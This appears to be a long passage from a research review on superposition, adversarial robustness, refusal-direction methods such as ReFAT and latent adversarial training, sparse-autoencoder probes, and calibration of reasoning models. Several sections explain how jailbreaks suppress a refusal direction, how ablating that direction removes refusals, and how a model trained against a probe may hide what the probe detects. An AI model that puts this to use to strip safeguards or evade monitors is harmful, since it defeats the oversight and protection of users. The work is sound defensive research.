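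Even suppressing only the carefully selected features would probably make the model's probabilities less trustworthy. If entropy is in nats, an average of 0.205 matches a model that gives one option about 95% on every question and another option the rest, but Llama answered only 63% of the questions correctly. The suppressed features had kept its probabilities more even on many questions that it still gets wrong, so suppressing them removes a sign of uncertainty that could have helped decide which questions to leave unanswered.

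## Why might robust networks be easier to interpret?

Researchers use adversarial training to make networks harder to fool, but it also seems to lead image classifiers to learn more interpretable features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 work by Engstrom and colleagues for this finding. One proposed explanation is that adversarial training reduces superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

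The superposition explanation depends on three claims: superposition makes networks fragile, robust training reduces superposition, and people find networks with less superposition easier to understand. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. Most of the evidence comes from toy models, which are so small and artificial that researchers know every feature in them, and from image classifiers.

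### Two features in one dimension

A layer with 100 dimensions can have at most 100 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 500 features as directions, some of them must overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which equals their cosine similarity.

Even a single dimension can hold two features if both are rare. Let f₁ be the strength of "mentions football" and f₂ the strength of "written in French", and store

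h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer can recover f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) for every text that has at most one of the features. A French text about football has both, so they partly or wholly cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in one text in 10,000, so doubling the layer's capacity this way causes few errors.

The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a purely linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Their definition of superposition therefore requires both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover the features.

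### How small changes add up

Suppose a layer stores features with strengths aᵢ along directions vᵢ of length 1. The readout for feature j is then

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + ∑ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is called interference. If feature j overlaps fifty others by 0.1 each, and an attacker changes each of those by 0.05, the readout moves by 50 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.25. No single change is large, and feature j itself has not changed at all.

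Ordinary inputs rarely cause this much interference, because few features are active at once and their positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. A network can also learn a negative bias that removes small false signals. A bias of −0.2 followed by a ReLU would remove the interference caused by two of the fifty features at full strength, but not all of the attacker's 0.25.

The attacker's gain from changing other features depends on how the change is limited. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing feature j alone moves its readout by 0.05, and changing the other fifty as well moves it by 0.30, six times as far. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best attack moves the readout only √(1 + 50 × 0.1²) ≈ 1.22 times as far as changing feature j alone by the same length.

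The argument goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper's toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then approximately reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The row of WᵀW for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition and roughly (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it. Each ε gives an attacker another way to change the reconstruction.

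Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable as one without superposition, and its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are good explanations that don't involve it.

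### Fragile patterns in the data

The main rival explanation is that the cause lies in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on real but fragile patterns, which help to predict the right answer on ordinary images but can stop doing so after a small perturbation. For example, photographs of dogs might tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of cats lack. A classifier trained only for accuracy would benefit from using this texture, but an attacker could add it to a photograph of a cat without anyone noticing.

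Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network on images altered by an attack and labelled with the wrong class that the attack aimed for. The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack through interference would also contain such information, because it activates combinations of useful features.

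The two explanations imply different effects of adding capacity. If crowding causes the fragility, giving each feature its own dimension should remove it. If the data cause it, a network with a dimension for every feature would still learn the faint texture, and an attacker could still exploit it.

### Does superposition make networks fragile?

Gorton and Lewis offer four lines of evidence that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples: a theoretical argument, two experiments on toy models and one on ResNet18, an image classifier. The theoretical argument is that superposition would explain many known facts. For example, attacks would look like noise because they change many unrelated features, and robust training would reduce accuracy because it uses up capacity. This is fairly weak support, since researchers knew these facts before anyone fitted the explanation to them.

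In the first toy experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They varied how often each feature was active, because models store more features when the features are rare. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models arranged features in opposite pairs, as in the football example. Changing how often features are active also changes the data used to test the models. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should hide the effect rather than create it, because an attacker has less to exploit when fewer features are active.

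Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the shape of an attack as well as its success. Their artificial task gives the network several numbers as evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. A matrix E compresses the evidence into a few dimensions, and each class c has a direction w_c that reads out its score. For an attack of limited Euclidean length, the change to the input that most favours class t over class s is

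δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

After training, the evidence for each class lies roughly along that class's own direction. The attack therefore changes each class's evidence in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and w_t − w_s, the target class's direction minus the source class's. Take three classes in two dimensions, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). If w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3. If w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, the same attack raises the evidence for class 2 by 1 unit and lowers it by 1 unit for class 1 and 1.41 units for class 3, so the largest change is to a class that seems unrelated to the attack.

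Attacks found by a standard search matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it kept the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer while leaving the correct answer the same.

They also varied the amount of compression. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes make the task harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions still had 87.2% accuracy under attack. In this task, all the input is real evidence for some class, so the network has no fragile patterns to learn. The experiments therefore show that superposition alone can make a network fragile.

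Similar networks also shared weaknesses. Only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another when the training data left the arrangement of classes largely to chance, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. A shared arrangement explains how an attack can transfer, but the result doesn't rule out the rival account, since two networks that learned the same fragile patterns would also be open to the same attacks.

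The results for real images are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They narrowed the layer just before the output to between two and ten dimensions. The "match" column gives the correlation between an attack's effect on the other classes and the effect predicted from the overlaps.

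| Dimensions for 10 classes | Average overlap | Match | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With two dimensions, the classes overlap heavily and attacks follow the overlaps. With ten, most of the overlap is gone and attacks no longer follow it, but they succeed about as often. Accuracy under attack is 20% of ordinary accuracy with two dimensions and 15% with ten.

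Stevinson and colleagues argue from the flat accuracy under attack that lower capacity alone does not explain the networks' fragility. In the same experiment, removing most of the overlap at the output did not make the networks robust. The attacks may exploit overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change, or fragile patterns in the images. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not necessary. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude from this research as a whole that controlled examples link shared directions to fragility, but that it is unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks.

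### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their toy model. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, too large to count as small perturbations.

Gorton and Lewis tested this more thoroughly. They trained toy models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs, where each attack's norm was a tenth of the input's. At the same sparsity, these robust models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In the one pair they examined closely, the ordinary model had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust models were also often harder to attack than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

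Nobody has a list of a real network's true features, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' hidden states more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

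An autoencoder may also have lower error on a robust network because that network stores fewer features, even if features never overlapped in the original network. Suppose robust training reduces the features in a 512-dimensional layer from 400 to 300. Neither network needs superposition, but the autoencoder would probably make smaller errors on the robust one because it has fewer features to reconstruct.

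Attacked images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, a strong attack increased the number of active features by a factor of 2.8, as would be expected if attacks work by changing many features slightly, but a weaker attack increased it by only 2%.

Bereska and colleagues estimate superposition in a different way and get a different answer. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and convert the entropy of the shares into a number of "effective features":

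F = exp(−∑ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, F is 2.56. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In toy models, where the correct value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with that value.

In networks of several sizes trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the number of effective features when the task was easy or the network had capacity to spare, so robust training does not always reduce superposition. It as much as doubled the number of features on tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with eight units in their single layer lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

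Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features for defence, while one short of capacity has to drop some features. Their results on three-class tasks don't fit this neatly, because moderate adversarial training tended to raise the number of features and stronger training lowered it, which they can't explain.

Bereska and colleagues' result for ResNet-18 seems to contradict that of Gorton and Lewis. The early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the deep layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. The tasks may explain the difference. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, whereas the ResNet-18 had to distinguish only ten. By Bereska and colleagues' account, a network of the same size should be more likely to lose features on the harder task.

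The disagreement could also come from the measures. In the example above, F rises from 2.56 to 4 if the network starts to use the same four features equally, even if their directions overlap no more than before. Applying both measures to the same networks would help show whether the tasks or the measures cause the disagreement.

An increase in effective features undermines the idea that robust networks are easier to interpret because they always contain fewer features. It does not disprove the claim that superposition makes networks fragile, since a network could store more features and still become more robust if their arrangement made interference less harmful.

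### Fragile features take up space

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes a reason why robust training sometimes reduces superposition. If some features are useful only until an attacker changes them, a network trained against attacks gains little by storing them. Dropping them leaves fewer features to fit into the same space, so the rest need to overlap less.

To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The data contained 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, to represent robust patterns, and 70 weak features, multiplied by 0.2, to represent fragile ones. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

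This result connects the two explanations of adversarial examples. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe would help crowd the network in Elhage and colleagues' account. Robust training would then help both by removing patterns that an attacker can change directly and by reducing interference among those that remain.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but its design makes the outcome likely. With these settings, an attack could change an input by a total length of roughly 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, so storing one would help little under attack. In photographs, fragile patterns need not be so much weaker than robust ones. Elimadi also chose the four levels of sparsity because adversarial training consistently removed more features at those levels. Outside that range, the two kinds of model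 either both dropped most features or both kept them all.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps than the others. This result needs checking because the printed formula uses WWᵀ, which compares the 20 dimensions with each other instead of the 100 features. The paper also counts a feature as dropped when its weights are close to zero, and the direction of such a short vector has little meaning.

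Stevinson and colleagues connect the two explanations differently. They think a feature's fragility depends on how the network represents it. The same pattern could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that affect the decision, and fragile if it overlaps them. The weak features in Elimadi's data are fragile before any network has learned them, so that experiment can't test this possibility.

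### Would people find such a network easier to read?

Less superposition would plausibly make networks easier to interpret. If each feature had its own neuron, a researcher could work out what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it. With superposition, one neuron may respond to football, French and several other things, so its activity alone would not show which of them is present.

But neurons can be hard to interpret even without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues use this kind of rotation to distinguish superposition from neurons having several meanings.

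Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, may reduce superposition while making individual neurons harder to read. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the number of effective features, a measure of superposition, by up to half. They cite earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner in which dropout caused neurons to respond to several features, because the network spread each feature over many neurons for redundancy.

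Robust networks could also be easier to interpret because their features are more familiar to people, regardless of how much those features overlap. A person looking at a photograph of a dog sees ears and fur, not a faint statistical texture, and robust training may remove the texture and keep the ears. Bereska and colleagues suggest that, in the networks that gained features, richer features closer to human perception may have replaced shortcuts that people can't interpret.

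None of the experiments above asked people to interpret the networks, so they provide no direct evidence about this last step. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that settling it would take measures of interpretability that their method doesn't provide, and Elimadi leaves it open. A useful test would also need a comparison with random directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns about equally often in the examples that most strongly activated trained neurons and in those that most strongly activated random directions. A convincing explanation of a neuron is therefore weak evidence that someone has understood it.

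### How much of this applies to language models?

Language models have more features than dimensions at their output. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which scores more than 128,000 tokens from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. Bereska and colleagues also applied their measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one early layer they found many times more effective features than neurons, although they give the number of features as 5,600 in one place and 10,000 in another. They did not measure how adversarial training would change this number.

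The closest evidence on robustness tests the reverse claim, that interpretable features are more robust. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that features with a single meaning were more robust to noisy inputs, wrong training labels and inputs from new domains. Preserving such features while fine-tuning a language model also reduced overfitting. These results don't cover attacks chosen to cause errors, so they don't test the interference argument.

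Attackers also have less freedom with text than with images, because they can't change a word by a tiny amount. They may not find a replacement word that raises every feature with a positive overlap and lowers every feature with a negative one. Attacks directly on hidden states don't have this limitation, so they would be a better test of the interference argument, though a less realistic one.

It is also unclear whether robust training would add or remove features in a language model. Bereska and colleagues suggest that very large models may escape limits on capacity and so could add features. Stevinson and colleagues argue that internet text contains so many different useful concepts that the number of features a model needs grows with its size. If they are right, even a large language model would be short of capacity, and robust training would be more likely to remove features.

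## Can knowledge of internal features make a model more robust?

Adversarial training usually searches for the most damaging perturbation without identifying which features it changes. If researchers already know which feature a behaviour depends on, they can skip the search and train the model to work without that feature. They can also remove features that a classifier should not rely on.

### Training a model to refuse without its main signal

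Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that this behaviour often depends on a single direction in the hidden states, called the refusal direction. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, a method that uses this direction to guide training.

They compute the refusal direction in the same way as the mean-shift direction for false answers:

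r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Each μ is an average hidden state at the last token of a request. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks move hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to r. When they restored the component along r to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence that the jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal signal.

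ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In randomly chosen cases, it removes the component along r from the hidden states, so the model has to learn to refuse using other information. Because training changes the hidden states, the method recomputes r every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The training data also includes 5,000 harmless examples, plus 150 that only sound dangerous, to discourage the model from refusing everything. ReFAT removes the component only during training, not when the model is in use.

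Yu and colleagues also claim that removing r approximates the worst possible perturbation, because it did more damage than most of 99 random ones. This is weak evidence, because in 4,096 dimensions, even the closest of 99 random directions to the worst one typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 with it. If damage is proportional to this similarity, a direction with a similarity of 0.05 would usually do more damage than all 99.

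The table shows how often attacks led the model to give a harmful answer. "Prompt attacks" is the average over four attacks that change only the prompt. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but never removes r. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for damaging changes to the hidden states. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

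| Model and training | Prompt attacks | Removal of r | MMLU accuracy | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 16.6% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 16.5% | 50.8% | 65.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 9.0% | 45.0% | 63.8% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 7.8% | 10.4% | 65.2% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 70.9% | 85.6% | 58.9% | 92.4% |
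| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 41.6% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 18.4% | 21.1% | 58.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, original | 34.8% | 92.8% | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 26.5% | 44.2% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 9.2% | 18.8% | 52.4% | 88.7% |

ReFAT did much better than refusal training on the same data, so the gain comes from removing r during training. It beat LAT by a very large margin when the attacker removed r, which is the attack ReFAT trains against, but by only 1.2 points on prompt attacks. A gap that small could be chance, since *INSEP* (2026), a later paper on protecting refusals, lists ReFAT's evaluation as having no repeated seeds.

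ReFAT made the models only slightly less useful. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points, and a conversation-quality score out of ten fell by at most 0.26. Refusal training alone lowered both scores at least as much, so the loss seems to come from the extra fine-tuning. Without any attack, however, Llama gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests after ReFAT, compared with 4.9% after refusal training. ReFAT needs much less computation than LAT. Each training step takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT.

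Some attacks still succeeded, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues computed r from instructions that looked very different from these attacks, and they recommend using more varied ones. Like truth probes, the refusal direction seems to depend on the wording of the examples used to find it.

### Strengthening one mechanism or building several

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. They also train the model to stop and refuse after it has begun a harmful answer. They report that this reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. Unlike Yu and colleagues in ReFAT, they compute the direction once, before training. When they tried updating it, it became unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. ReFAT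 may therefore sometimes remove a direction that matters little, although its results suggest that this is too rare to ruin the training.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) object that both methods protect a single existing mechanism. Their method finds a direction that the model needs in order to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds a new direction, removes both, and repeats. The aim is a model with several mechanisms, each able to cause a refusal on its own.

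Across six prompt attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests. The second figure matters because a model can resist attacks by refusing too many requests. For Llama-2-7B, plain refusal training reduced attack success from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the model then answered only 30% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 72%.

The rule for choosing directions does little to ensure that they are independent, because it accepts a new direction of length 1 if the part not shared with earlier directions is longer than 0.00001. However, Coalson and Hong report separate analyses in which the trained models had several directions that could independently cause refusals. This redundancy helps only if attacks don't weaken all the directions at once.

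### Removing a cue that fits the labels

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used features to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong cue. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. A mean-shift direction would not help, because the difference between the two groups' averages mixes profession with gender.

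Sparse autoencoders can separate the two without any gender labels. Marks and colleagues first estimated how much the classifier depends on each feature. If a feature has strength a and the classifier's loss is m, removing the feature changes the loss by approximately

−a × ∂m/∂a

For example, if a feature has strength 2 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.3, removing the feature raises the loss by about 0.6. The researchers used a more accurate estimate, which averages the slope over ten points, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. They read texts on which each feature was active and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote words associated with women. They removed those 55 and, in one version of the experiment, retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

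The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Accuracy on worst group | Predictions matching gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

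The repaired classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, but its accuracy fell slightly on the two groups in the training data, which the table doesn't show directly. If a is the accuracy on those two groups and b the accuracy on the other two, then profession accuracy is (a + b)/2 and the share of predictions matching gender is (a + 1 − b)/2. Solving these equations shows that removing the features raised b from 24.5% to 84.5% and lowered a from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining brought a back up to 95.1%.

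The method depended on interpretability. When Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even when they used balanced labels to help choose 55 neurons to remove, profession accuracy rose only to 75.5%.

Still, this is one task on a very small model, and gender is an easy cue to recognise. A person might not notice a subtler cue, such as a difference in punctuation. The autoencoders also missed 1 to 15% of the variance in the hidden states, and reading features can't reveal a cue in that remainder.

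### Are sparse features better inputs for a probe?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data rather than test results to choose the best method, first from ordinary methods only and then with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also did not improve average performance when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

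Robustness to distribution shift is the more relevant test here, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the eight datasets that measured it. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on its French translation, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

Removing irrelevant features can't fix this problem, because the feature is relevant but fails on the new input. Kantamneni and colleagues tried removal on three shifted datasets, using one language model to describe the features and another to rank their relevance. AUROC rose by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. They report an increase of 0.077 on the third but conclude that the task needs all eight features, so the change was probably a decrease. Removal suited the biographies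 better because the useful features still worked and only the classifier's reliance on gender had to change.

SAE features can reveal a flaw in a dataset, but simpler tools may reveal it too. A feature that responds mostly to punctuation distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found they could have discovered this difference by applying an ordinary probe to a large collection of text and checking where its scores were highest.

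### Refusal features on disguised requests

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They identified seven SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B that affect refusal across many kinds of harmful request. They then trained one probe on these features and another on the full hidden states, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The test included harmful requests reworded to seem harmless, but only those that the model answered.

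| Model | Probe | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Full hidden state | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full hidden state | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The refusal features seem far more robust, but the scores for disguised requests don't measure how well a probe detects harm. Yeo and colleagues count a probe as right if it labels these requests "harmless", because the model failed to refuse them. Consistent with this, a probe trained on random features of Gemma scored 0 on plain requests and 1.0 on disguised ones, as it would if it labelled everything harmless.

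The ranking is therefore reversed for someone who wants to catch harmful requests. On Llama, the ordinary probe labelled 97% of the disguised requests harmful, while the probe on refusal features labelled only 34% harmful. The SAE features are better at predicting whether the model will refuse. This could be useful alongside a harm probe, since the most urgent requests to catch are harmful ones that the model is unlikely to refuse. However, the comparison doesn't show that the features have to be sparse, because an ordinary probe restricted to the refusal direction might predict refusals just as well.

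Changing these features while a model is running has also had mixed results. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying refusal features made a model more robust to jailbreaks but worse on several benchmarks. *Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that changing one SAE feature reduced unnecessary refusals without harming safety or general ability, and that this worked better than earlier methods based on full hidden states.

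### When refusal becomes easier to locate

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B.

Abbas and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of harmless requests from those of harmful ones and found the directions that explained most of the variance in these differences. The top two directions explained about 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after adversarial training on the input vectors. They then removed a refusal direction from each model, using directions computed from the model itself and from other models, and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

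| Model | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training on inputs | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT protects a model against directions taken from other models but makes it more vulnerable to its own. The evidence for the added vulnerability is weaker than it looks, because the confidence intervals for 16.9% and 20.4% overlap and the first column uses a different attack on each model. When the same direction is used to attack all three models, the LAT model refuses most often. An attacker who can choose among the directions would use the LAT model's against any of the three, and the LAT model would still refuse slightly more often than the others.

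The results show that a compact representation can be a single point of failure. The direction from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models, and removing it left every model answering more than four in five harmful requests. Low interference might make a feature easier to read, according to superposition theory, but it could also make the feature easier to remove without damaging anything else. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since LAT nearly halved the success of prompt attacks on Llama-3-8B but gave little protection against removal of the refusal direction.

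Training data may affect how many dimensions a model relies on for refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a model with 1 billion parameters and linked fragile refusals to training examples that begin with the same few words. Varying those openings is fairly simple, and it can spread the changes from training over more dimensions and make refusal harder to remove. The approach still needs testing on larger models.

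LAT may also affect monitors that read hidden states. In Abbas and colleagues' plots, harmful and harmless requests seemed less separated after LAT, but the plots show only two dimensions and the researchers did not test a probe. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe less reliable, because the model may learn to represent the property the probe is meant to detect in a way it misses, while behaving the same.

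## Does written reasoning give confidence that readers can check?

Unlike probes and sparse features, written reasoning doesn't require access to a model's hidden states. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A user can ask it to finish with a stated confidence, such as 80%, and so get both an uncertainty estimate and what looks like an explanation for it. The estimate can be accurate even if the explanation is not, so they need to be tested separately.

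### Reasoning models and their ordinary versions

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models built from four base models with ordinary versions of those base models. All the models had about 32 billion parameters and answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets contain factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous search queries), and four contain difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model received the same instructions to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence ranges.

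Besides the ECE and AUROC, Yoon and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and correctness:

Brier = (1/N) ∑ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the stated confidence, and zᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. However, the published results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places on all six datasets, which is probably a copying error. Leaving out one of these models gives 27 of 30, which is still a clear result.

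On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for its ordinary version, with nearly the same accuracy. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.782 against 0.769, so its level of confidence improved more than its ranking of answers. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the better calibration, because another reasoning model, GLM-Z1, was 7 points less accurate than its ordinary version on NonambigQA but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

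Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which part matters, then had the model state an answer and its confidence based on the rest. They used GPT-4.1 for the more delicate edits.

| Reasoning available to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No discussion of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
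| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Among the partial edits, removing the alternatives and backtracking harmed calibration most, while accuracy hardly changed. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the gain in calibration comes from revising the reasoning along the way. But the edit also shortens the text and leaves a one-sided case for the answer, so a comparison with deleting the same amount of other text would help. The experiment still shows that the stated confidence depends on what the reasoning contains.

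Without hedges such as "maybe", the model became overconfident, but its stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA it then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers at 65% were generally wrong. In this test, the hedges did more to lower confidence overall than to separate wrong answers from right ones, so a reader may be wrong to take "maybe" as a sign that a particular answer is doubtful.

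Ordinary models also improved when their prompts included three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reasoning itself and not from special training.

### Confident errors on hard questions

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks. The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong. They seemed well calibrated on easy benchmarks but did badly on hard ones, such as SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

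An overconfident model can appear well calibrated on benchmarks where its accuracy is high. For example, a model whose stated confidence is always 90% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 on a benchmark where it gets 85% right, and 0.60 on one where it gets 30% right. Across benchmarks, Gemini's accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −1, as they would if its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The correlation was weaker for Claude, at −0.69, and Claude was the best calibrated of the four models overall.

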